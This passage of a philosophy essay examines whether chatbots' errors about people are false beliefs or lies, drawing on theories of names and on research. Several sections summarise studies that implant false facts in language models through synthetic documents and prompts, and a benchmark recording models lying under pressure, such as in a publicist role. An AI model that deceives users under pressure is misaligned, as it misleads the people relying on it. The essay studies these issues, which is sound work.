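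The user's "Dana Orwin" refers to Orwin on both the causal and cluster theories. On the causal theory, the user got the name from Orwin's website or from a friend, and the chain leads back to her. On the cluster theory, the user's own descriptions, such as "the solicitor I'm about to hire", fit her. So "she" in the model's answer refers to Orwin, and the accusation is false of her. The other solicitor fits every description in the answer, but the reference of "she" depends on the user's descriptions, not the model's.

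Kripke discussed pronouns of this kind in his 1977 paper. One person says of a woman and the man she is with, "Her husband is kind to her", but the man is not her husband. A second person can reply "No, he isn't", where "he" is the husband (the semantic referent), or "He is kind to her, but he isn't her husband", where "he" is the man she is with (the speaker's referent). In both replies, the pronoun refers to someone the first speaker had already singled out, in words or in thought, and not to a stranger who happens to fit what the second person goes on to say.

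If the chatbot repeats the name instead of using a pronoun, the argument is less direct. Koch allows that a chatbot could take over a name's reference from a message in the chat. The model doesn't usually train on the message, so it keeps the reference only for that chat, but that is long enough to give an answer. Taking over reference this way also fills the gap in Koch's account for names that don't occur in the training text, because the answer continues the use of the name in the user's question.

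When a name in the output also occurs in the user's prompt, it could continue the user's use or an older one from training. People face the same choice. Suppose someone asks "How tall is my neighbor Michael Jordan?" and a friend, thinking of the basketball player, answers "Michael Jordan is 1.98 metres tall". The friend's sentence was an answer to the question, and the questioner was entitled to take it as one, even if we might say that the friend was talking about a different man. A friend who noticed the mistake would say "Sorry, I was thinking of someone else", which admits that the reply answered the question wrongly. With a chatbot, it is doubtful that there is anyone to have the basketball player in mind, so there is less reason to disregard the question when deciding whom the name refers to.

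A descriptivist can reach the same result in case B by giving "the person this user calls Mara Lind" a weight of just over a sixth. A lower weight would be odd, since the answer is meant to tell the user about that person.

A user's question can't give the model's answer a referent if the question itself refers to no one. Researchers made up a basketball player called "Wilson Brown" to see whether a model would invent a career for him. The answer "He played for Chicago" would be about no one, even if there are real men called Wilson Brown, because the researchers weren't referring to any of them.

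The question also doesn't help with people whom the model brings up itself. If the user asks "Which solicitors in Leeds have lost their licences?" and the model's list includes Dana Orwin, the model isn't picking up her name from the user. Here the rival theories differ on what the name refers to. If the name has a history in the training text, Koch can say that it refers to the woman at the start of that history. If the model has put the name together by chance, it may refer to no one. On the cluster theory, the name refers to whoever fits the model's stored descriptions, if it has any. A descriptivist excuse is therefore more plausible for a name that the model introduces than for one that the user has asked about.

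### Retrieved documents

When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the names on the pages it finds already refer to particular people, because someone wrote the pages about them. A model can therefore produce a name whose reference comes from those pages rather than from its weights or the user.

Suppose that the search for "Dana Orwin" finds a disciplinary tribunal's notice about the other solicitor, and that she is also called Dana Orwin. The text in front of the model now contains two uses of the name, one by the user for the woman they are about to hire and one by the tribunal for the woman who took the money. The model may answer in different ways:

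- "The tribunal's notice states: 'Dana Orwin took money from a client.'" The name is inside a quotation, so it refers to the woman the tribunal wrote about, and the report of the notice is accurate.
- "I found a notice about a solicitor called Dana Orwin who took money from a client." This is also true. It introduces someone by description and leaves open whether she is the woman the user asked about.
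- "She took money from a client." This answers the user's question, so it is about the user's Orwin and is false.

The first two answers may still mislead, because the user will naturally assume that the notice is about the solicitor they named. In the third, the chatbot has in effect treated the two women as one, by attaching a true statement on the page about one of them to the other. Kripke's two men made the same mistake when they took Smith for Jones, and descriptivism isn't needed to explain it.

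This case is harder for the cluster theory than Mara Lind's. A descriptivist might reasonably count what a system has just read, as one would with a person, even though retrieved text disappears when the conversation ends and so is not a stored description. Every detail in the notice fits the other solicitor, and only the description from the question fits the user's Orwin. If that description has weight w and the notice has the rest, the user's Orwin scores w and the other solicitor scores 1 − w, so the name refers to the user's Orwin only if w is more than a half. One sixth was enough in case B because the radio host already fitted two of the model's other descriptions, but here the user's Orwin fits none of the others. A more detailed notice would lower w unless the descriptivist limited the notice's total weight.

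On the cluster theory, search can make reference shift more likely, even though it makes answers easier to check. Training on the lives of two women named Dana Orwin mixes their details in the weights, where nobody can easily separate them. A search result keeps the details of the woman the user didn't ask about on one page, and they all fit her. If the answer links to that page, the user can open it and see that it is about a different Dana Orwin.

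Sometimes a system retrieves pages about several people with the same name and combines them into one biography. A reader who had asked about one solicitor would naturally take "she" to refer to that solicitor throughout. One could instead let the name refer, in each sentence, to the woman whose page the sentence came from, but then most of the sentences would be true even though no one had lived the life the biography describes. An answer meant to cover several people should have listed them separately.

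## Is a confident error about a person a false belief?

When a chatbot answers a question about Dana Orwin with "She took money from a client", the sentence can be false of her even if the chatbot doesn't believe it. The chatbot has a false belief about Orwin only if it has a state enough like a belief, the state is about Orwin, and what it represents is false of her.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. If the model made up the theft for this one reply, the sentence may not express any lasting state. If the state refers by description, it may be a belief about another solicitor. And if Orwin did take the money, the chatbot may have a true belief about her.

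### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Philosophers don't agree on what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which define belief in terms of representations inside the thinker, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by how it corresponds to behaviour. *Interpretationism*, a close relative of dispositionalism, attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to a system if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Saying that someone buys a coffee at a café because she wants coffee and thinks she can get it there is far simpler than explaining the purchase by describing her cells. Gravity, however, explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more.

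Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give these examples in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they use interpretationism to argue that language models may have beliefs. They call the rival view *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. In a photocopied biography, the name "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because the biographer used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald think a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in this way too, because the model takes its words from human text and is sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. It is harder for bibliotechnism to explain how a name that the model invents could refer to anything.

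Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who they were. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid during the Revolution and was executed. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. Presumably no one had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. For an interpretationist, this is evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs.

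A bibliotechnist could reply that the reference comes from human intentions elsewhere, such as those of the user who asked for the name. Lederman and Mahowald answer that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random prompt generator had happened to produce their request. Someone who doubts that models mean anything by themselves has little reason to agree. But Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs.

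Under interpretationism, we can attribute false beliefs as easily as true ones. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that Mara Lind has a fraud conviction, advises a charity against making her its treasurer, and expects her to fail a background check. We can predict all of this by assuming that it believes she has a conviction. If it recommended her as treasurer, the assumption would be much less useful.

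Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models are predictable in this way. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case they put 16 questions to the model. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet at stated odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

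logit(probability of "yes") = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are constants that they estimated for each question. If a is 0 and z is 0.6, the model says "yes" 60 per cent of the time when b is 1, but about 88 per cent of the time when b is 5. A high b therefore means that the model acts almost as if it had a fixed threshold.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of cases in the right order, and the inferred belief accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing each case a second number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The Werewolf questions come closest to testing beliefs about people, since each is about one player, but the model reads about that player in the game's transcript and doesn't have to recall anything. The method would also work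 for testing whether a model believes Mara Lind has a conviction, using questions about her whose answers would be different if she had one.

Smolin and Wilder also ran several continuations from the same point in a model's reasoning. The degree of belief changed as the reasoning went on, so they think it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to a single run rather than to the model in general. This could apply to a one-off invention. Once the chatbot has written that Orwin stole from a client, it may rely on that claim for the rest of the chat, for example when helping the user write to the regulator. One could call that a false belief that lasts as long as the chat, even though a new chat would produce a different story.

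Dispositional theories also look at what a system is disposed to do, but differ over which dispositions count. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a theory *narrow* if it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, and *wide* if it includes them. On a wide theory, someone who believes that Orwin is honest might have to be disposed to feel surprised at news that Orwin had stolen something, and whether a chatbot has beliefs might then depend on whether it is conscious. Narrow theories are more popular. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. To have beliefs, a chatbot would therefore also need something like desires, perhaps a tendency to give users helpful answers. On almost all the theories *AI Wellbeing* considers, language agents, which are programs built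 around a language model, can have beliefs.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

In 2024, before Smolin and Wilder's experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings. Researchers can, however, see every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal marker of truth, a way in which the model distinguishes sentences it treats as true from those it treats as false. Researchers usually look for one with a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to classify sentences from the model's internal vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein give four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief, each of which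 a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads off should be mostly right on settled questions that the model ought to be able to answer.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result, and a model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it isn't.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the marker should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
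- **Use.** The model should rely on the marker when it produces text. If researchers shift its marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Accuracy applies to the marker's general record, not to every sentence, so a model can meet it and still hold some false beliefs. If a probe that is reliable on settled facts shows that the model treats "Mara Lind has a fraud conviction" as true, and she has no such conviction, researchers have found a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein want to establish the method on true beliefs first so that researchers can later use it to detect systematic errors. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training text, which would allow for a model trained entirely on lies, but thought this too hard to test.

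The probes available in 2024 didn't meet these standards well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built some that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently picked up some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Their measurements were incoherent, but this doesn't show whether the model itself has coherent beliefs.

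### Indifference to truth

Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from *bullshitting*. A liar cares about the truth, if only to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit in this sense. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and "soft" if he doesn't (Fisher 2024). They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, which requires only a lack of concern for truth.

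A bullshitter can still have beliefs. A politician who praises a town without caring whether the praise is true presumably believes that he is in that town. So even if an answer about Orwin is bullshit, the model may have beliefs, perhaps even one about her that the answer doesn't express.

In *Correction*, a note amending their article, Hicks, Humphries and Slater see "strong reasons" to think that ChatGPT lacks beliefs that it intends to share, and cite an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann. That paper is weak support for denying that models have beliefs at all. It showed that existing probes were unreliable, but according to Herrmann and Levinstein, it also argued that we can't conclude that a model doesn't keep track of truth just because it was trained to predict text. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people keep track of truth in many matters because doing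 so helps with that. Similarly, predicting text about Angela Merkel might be easier for a system that represents which claims about her are true.

Fisher thinks that models can bullshit but don't have to. She says a model does so when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its claim is true. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it described how he lost his balance at the edge and came out soaked and smiling. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suggests that the system had begun to check its answers, though she couldn't see what had changed. The pond story is a good candidate for bullshit because nothing suggests that the model had stored it, and the accident came from Fisher's question.

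A more radical objection is that models have nothing inside them that could be true or false. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that they represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas only whole sentences or propositions can be true. On this view, a model has no notion of truth, unlike a human bullshitter, who could tell the truth if he wanted to. None of the model's errors would then be a false belief. But a model could process one token at a time and still represent something larger, just as a reader can see one word at a time and still grasp a sentence. Whether models treat some claims as true is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it by giving models false claims.

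### Implanted false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Some were obviously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible technical errors or false accounts of recent events. One of the false accounts was about a real person, the golfer Dustin Johnson, rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

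They compared three methods. The first was a prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, directly changed the weights that seemed to hold particular facts. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model further on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

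Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model held each belief. A model that really believed cakes bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, should do more than repeat the figure. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. They also tested whether the belief would survive a challenge, by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the belief over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the false claim internally the way it represented true ones.

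Prompted models often used the false fact in related tasks but abandoned it under pressure. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Synthetic documents worked much better, and most of the beliefs they produced survived the challenges. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning made little difference. The model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

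The obviously false facts were more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary truth probes of a model's internals classified most false facts as true, whether it had learned them from documents or just been given them in a prompt, so passing this test didn't guarantee that a belief would survive an argument. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

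Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for each false fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked place in the prompt. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the same place. Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter model answering simple questions acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When users pushed back, the model gave up these beliefs more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. They also warn that when they rewarded a model for not mentioning the prompt, they were training it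 to pass their own test.

These results count against the view that models have nothing like beliefs, because a false claim can come to guide a model's answers on other subjects and withstand argument as its genuine knowledge does. They don't show that ordinary errors about people behave the same way. Very few private people are the subject of 40,000 documents, and a model may drop an error it picked up from one page the first time someone challenges it. Researchers could run the same tests on errors they didn't plant.

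The false claim that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV is also clearly about Johnson. Other golfers did turn it down, but the trained model presumably still had many correct descriptions of Johnson. So even on the cluster version, the name refers to him and the claim is false, as with Karpathy and the ImageNet paper.

### How much error a belief can survive

Donald Davidson argued that a belief can be about something only if the believer has many other true beliefs about it. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he questioned whether some ancients believed the earth was flat. We think of the earth as one of several large, solid bodies that circle a hot star. If the ancients believed none of this, Davidson wondered whether they were thinking about the earth at all. He thought that if too many of a person's beliefs were false, nothing would determine what they were about.

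This resembles the cluster theory's limit on error, but Davidson had a different reason for it. He asked how we could work out what a stranger thinks from only the stranger's words and behaviour. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, an interpreter cannot begin without assuming that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true. This *principle of charity* applies first to obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and allows for many mistakes about monetary policy or quantum computing.

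Large language models easily meet this requirement for most subjects. *Language Without Propositions* objects that interpreting models charitably understates how often they hallucinate. But Davidson didn't require a particular error rate on hard questions, and a chatbot that invents a solicitor's disciplinary record is typically right about what solicitors do, what a client account is and where Leeds is. We can understand its accusation only because it is right about those things.

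But general knowledge doesn't determine which solicitor the belief is about. A model can know all about the legal profession and nothing about Dana Orwin. If Davidson's requirement applies to her in particular, the model has no belief about her, although the user's question may still make its sentence about her. Kripke would object that the requirement is too strong, because someone who has heard only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is wrong about Einstein. Davidson could answer that this speaker also believes, correctly, that Einstein was a man, that he is famous and that people call him "Einstein". These beliefs don't single Einstein out without the name, but they may be enough to give the false belief a subject if the name connects them to him.

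Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) describes a case in which much more is missing. Mrs T, who as a young woman had followed the news of President McKinley's assassination, gradually lost her memory in old age. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she would still answer that he was assassinated, but she could no longer say who he was, whether he was dead, or even what an assassination is. Stich thought most people would deny that she still believed McKinley was assassinated.

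On Kripke's theory, Mrs T's "McKinley" plausibly still refers to McKinley, since she learned the name from people who used it for him. So a person's word can keep its reference even when she no longer knows enough to hold a belief using it. The same could be true of a model that has read only the one-sentence article crediting Peano with Gödel's proof and knows nothing about proofs, arithmetic or people. Even if its "Peano" refers to Peano, it is doubtful that the model believes anything about him.

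The mechanically edited models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments were a little like Mrs T in that they could retain part of a fact without its implications. Most chatbots are not like her. A chatbot that has stored a fraud conviction under Mara Lind's name will normally also have stored that fraud is a crime, that convictions come from courts, and that employers might care about them. If it repeats the accusation but its other answers about Lind reflect none of this, there is less reason to call the accusation a belief.

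### Where the error goes when the reference shifts

Suppose that a model does have beliefs, and that its "Gödel" refers to whoever proved the incompleteness theorem. If Schmidt proved it, the belief that Gödel proved the theorem is about Schmidt and true, so the third condition seems to fail. But a model that can answer a user's questions about Gödel has presumably also learned that "Gödel" is somebody's name. It then has at least these two beliefs:

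1. Gödel proved the theorem.
2. Gödel is the man other people call "Gödel".

Together they imply a third:

3. The man other people call "Gödel" proved the theorem.

The third belief is false because other people use "Gödel" for the man who took Schmidt's manuscript. The belief mentions the name without using it to refer to anyone, so changing what the model's own "Gödel" refers to can't make it true. Reference shift makes the first belief, about who proved the theorem, true of Schmidt. But it makes the second belief, about who bears the name, false, because people call Schmidt "Schmidt".

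A descriptivist might object that other people's names refer by description too. If most people know Gödel only for the theorem, then they also refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", and the third belief is true. This is a fair objection to the word "call", but we can restate the argument without it. In the story, one man has "Gödel" on his passport and answers to it. He bears that name no matter whom other people refer to when they say it. He didn't prove the theorem, so a model that believes the man with "Gödel" on his passport proved it has a false belief.

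Changing the weights doesn't help either. Suppose the only descriptions are "bears the name 'Gödel'", with weight w, and "proved the theorem", with weight 1 − w, and the threshold is a half. Then Gödel scores w and Schmidt scores 1 − w.

| Weight w | "Gödel" refers to | "Gödel proved the theorem" | "Gödel bears the name 'Gödel'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| below a half | Schmidt | true | false |
| exactly a half | no one | not true | not true |
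| above a half | Gödel | false | true |

The weights determine which belief is false, but they can't make both true, because no man both proved the theorem and has the name. The same argument applies whenever a speaker attributes two properties to one person and nobody has both.

The argument has to change slightly for case B, in which the book, the birth year and the conviction belong to a namesake of the radio host. Both women are called "Mara Lind", so a belief about who bears that name needn't be false. But the model also believes that Mara Lind hosts a radio programme in Tromsø. Its beliefs together imply that someone who hosts such a programme has a fraud conviction. If no other host in Tromsø has one, this is false whichever woman the name refers to.

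The descriptivist does better if the model has stored only the namesake's details and nothing about radio or Tromsø. All its stored descriptions are then true of one woman named Mara Lind. A causal theorist could agree that these beliefs are true, since the text they came from was about her. The mistake happens only when a user asks about the radio host and the model answers with what it knows about the namesake. If the model has a false belief here, it is that the woman this user is asking about has a fraud conviction. That belief lasts only as long as the conversation, but it is what leads the model to accuse the wrong woman.

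### A model that doesn't know whose name it is

The argument assumes that the model represents more than a link between the word "Gödel" and a proof. The model must in some way treat "Gödel" as a person's name, take the bearer and the prover to be the same man, and be able to combine the two beliefs. A descriptivist could deny that the model does this. Perhaps the word in the prompt just makes "proved the incompleteness theorem" a likely continuation, and the model has no view about who bears the name.

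We can test for the second belief by asking questions that depend on it, such as whose name would be on the prover's passport or how an old colleague should have addressed a letter to him. If the model answers "Kurt Gödel" across different wordings and relies on that answer in other tasks, an interpretationist or a dispositionalist has the same kind of evidence for the belief about the name as for the belief about the proof. A descriptivist who accepts such evidence for the first belief can't reasonably ignore it for the second.

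Lederman and Mahowald's example suggests that models can also distinguish a person from his name. GPT-4 had to state facts about Robespierre under an invented name without using his real one. If beliefs and intentions explain this behaviour, one of those beliefs is presumably that other people don't call him "Marion Starlight". A defender of bibliotechnism will want another explanation, but will also deny that the model has the true belief about Schmidt.

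Representationalists need more evidence than a model's answers, because two consistent answers might come from separate parts of the network that the model never combines. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, a model that marks "Gödel proved the theorem" and "Gödel bears the name 'Gödel'" as true should also mark "Someone who bears the name 'Gödel' proved the theorem" as true. If it didn't, the descriptivist could say that the model never draws the false conclusion. But the belief about the name would still be false of Schmidt, so the model would have one false belief instead of two.

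The descriptivist's denial is most plausible for a very limited model, such as one that has read a single sentence about Peano. It may have no idea that people have names, in which case it has no second belief that could be false instead. But such a model also lacks nearly everything that Mrs T had lost, so it is unlikely to have the first belief either. To have a true belief about the wrong person and no false ones, a model would need to know enough about the world to believe that someone proved a theorem, but not enough to have any view about whose name it was using.

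### Beliefs about no one

Reference failure doesn't remove the error either. On Russell's analysis, a belief is false if its content is given by descriptions that fit no one, as in case C. On Strawson's account, the belief is neither true nor false, but the believer is still wrong to think that such a person exists.

Researchers can measure something close to this last belief. To test whether implanting false facts had impaired a model's ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones, Sutradhar and Roger asked it "Is e real or fictional?", replacing e with a name, and recorded the probability it assigned to "real" as the next word. They compared the average for 24 real things with the average for fictional ones, which included both famous examples, such as Hogwarts, and their own inventions, such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse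 at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of its ability. Asking the same question about *Matter of Bourguignon*, the nonexistent court case, could help show whether a model that cites it also treats it as real.

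## Can a model be honest about a person it misdescribes?

A chatbot that believes Mara Lind has a fraud conviction is honest when it says so, even if she has none. A true statement can also be dishonest if the speaker doesn't believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each. George isn't lying when he tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, because he mistakenly believes it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but to mislead the guards he says that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

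On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Philosophers widely accept that a liar asserts something he disbelieves. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, they still debate whether the statement must also be false and whether the liar must intend to deceive. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have recently dropped the intention to deceive, which would make it easier to accuse a chatbot of lying, since its intentions are hard to establish. But a chatbot that sincerely misdescribes Mara doesn't disbelieve what it says, so it isn't lying, whether or not lying requires an intention to deceive.

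### A true answer about the wrong woman

Suppose everything a chatbot has stored under "Mara Lind" comes from the namesake, who has a fraud conviction. A user asks about the radio host, and the chatbot answers "Mara Lind has a fraud conviction". On the cluster version without deference, the answer is about the namesake. It is true and matches the chatbot's belief, but the user now believes something false about the radio host.

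The chatbot's honesty depends on whether it distinguished the woman it had information about from the woman the user asked about. If it took them to be the same person, it made an honest mistake. This is probably the usual case, since a model may have only a shared name to tell it whom the user means.

The chatbot might instead have failed to consider evidence it had that there were two women, such as search results with birth years twenty years apart. It still believes what it says, so it isn't lying, but it has been careless.

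If the chatbot represents the women as different people and gives the answer so that the user will confuse them, it is deceiving the user. The Stanford entry describes a similar case. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she went out with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary hasn't lied, because she believes what she said, but she has tried to mislead John.

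The theory of names affects whether the chatbot has lied only in this deceptive case. If "Mara Lind" refers to the namesake, the chatbot has misled the user with a true statement, as Mary did. If the user's question makes the name refer to the radio host, the chatbot has said something about her that it believes is false, which is a lie. Descriptivism would therefore imply that the chatbot misled the user rather than lied, but the chatbot would still be at fault. Some philosophers count a deliberately misleading true statement as a lie, and for them the theory of names makes no difference here.

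Reference failure can also let a speaker deceive people without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a beggar with no children who says "All my children need medical attention". If he thinks this is neither true nor false because he has no children, then he doesn't believe it is false, so he isn't lying on the traditional definition. Likewise, a chatbot that knew *Matter of Bourguignon* didn't exist, and agreed with Strawson about such sentences, could invent the court's ruling without lying, though it would still be deceiving its readers. If it also told them that the case existed, it would be lying on any of these definitions.

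### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

To test a model's honesty, researchers need to find out what it believes and then give it a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with about 1,500 examples. Each concerns a claim whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The test has three steps:

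1. Researchers ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral way. If the claim has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
2. They raise the same matter in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide.
3. A second model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief. If they conflict, the model has lied.

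Accuracy is a separate measure, which compares the model's belief with the facts. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate and repeats its error under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues don't try to settle whether models believe things as people do. They choose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking each answer for an intention to deceive.

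The researchers tested 30 models, which are now old. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to be less honest. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its answer had been true, its reply agreed with their verdict in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. Their automatic scoring agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

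The usual MASK score is the share of examples in which the model didn't lie. This is a generous measure because evasive answers and examples where the model had no consistent belief also count as not lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4 per cent, but no model in the study was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. So at least 27 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's examples must have produced an evasion or no consistent belief.

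Scores have risen a lot since then, at least for Anthropic's models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4 per cent on MASK, equal to the best earlier Claude score. It correctly answered 70.2 per cent of the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, compared with about 46 per cent for the best earlier Claude model. The model had learned much more without becoming more honest, as measured by MASK.

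A preview of an independent study, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old pattern, in which honesty falls as training computation rises, but two are much more honest than the pattern predicts. The preview also warns that the score depends partly on which model is used as the judge, so small differences between published scores may not mean much.

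### When the referent makes no difference

MASK compares two answers from the same model, so it doesn't matter who a name refers to as long as it refers to the same person in both. Suppose the radio host Mara Lind has a clean record, but her namesake has a fraud conviction. When asked neutrally, a chatbot consistently says Mara Lind has a fraud conviction. When told to act as her publicist, it says she has a clean record.

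| Whom "Mara Lind" refers to in both answers | "She has a fraud conviction" (neutral) | "She has a clean record" (under pressure) | Does the second answer match the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the radio host | false | true | no |
| the namesake | true | false | no |
| no one | not true | not true | no |

The referent determines which answer is true, but the answers don't match whoever the referent is. In the top row the chatbot, like Ibbieta, says something true that it believes to be false. A company that used descriptivism to defend its chatbot's accuracy therefore couldn't use it to answer a charge of dishonesty. A cluster theorist and a causal theorist can also agree on the test score even if they disagree about every referent.

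The comparison fails if the prompts change whom the name refers to. Suppose the neutral question is "Does Mara Lind have a fraud conviction?" Most of what the model has stored is about the namesake, so it answers "yes" about her. In the pressure prompt, the model works for Mara Lind, who hosts a radio programme in Tromsø, and a listener has asked about a conviction. The model answers "no" about the radio host. Both answers could be sincere, but MASK would record a lie.

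MASK can also make the opposite error and miss a lie. If the pressure prompt comes from an editor who wants a scandal about the radio host, the model may answer "yes" although it believes she has a clean record. Since it also answered "yes" to the neutral question, which was about the namesake, MASK would record no lie.

These errors are unlikely in questions about the US poverty rate or a very famous person, but private people often share names. A tester can guard against the errors by putting the same identifying details in every prompt and asking afterwards which Mara Lind the model meant. Every prompt should also use the same name. If one prompt says "Mara Lind" and another gives only her married name, the model may contradict itself about one woman because it hasn't linked the two names, which isn't dishonest either.

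Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, raise a similar problem about beliefs. In one of their examples, taken from MASK, a model plays a publicist for a well-known family. It confirms that a relative was convicted of a crime when asked directly, but denies it to a curious local man. The name is distinctive enough that the model surely means the same person both times. Hopkins and colleagues point out, though, that a model might hold different beliefs while it plays a part, in which case this apparent lie wouldn't show dishonesty. The designers of MASK tried to prevent such changes in belief by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. Keeping the identifying details the same would similarly help keep the referent the same.

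### Factual questions measure something else

Tests of factual knowledge compare a model's answers with an answer key, not with the model's beliefs. In the key, each name refers to the person the public ordinarily uses it for. If a question asks when the radio host was born and the model gives the namesake's birth year, the answer counts as wrong, even if a descriptivist would say that the model's sentence was true of the namesake. This is a sensible way to score truthfulness, because the user wanted to know about the radio host. But it doesn't measure honesty, because a sincere mistake and a deliberate falsehood get the same score.

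Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports the measures separately. Anthropic measured factual accuracy with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model answers without searching. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 (within the margin of error) and above every other Claude model. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

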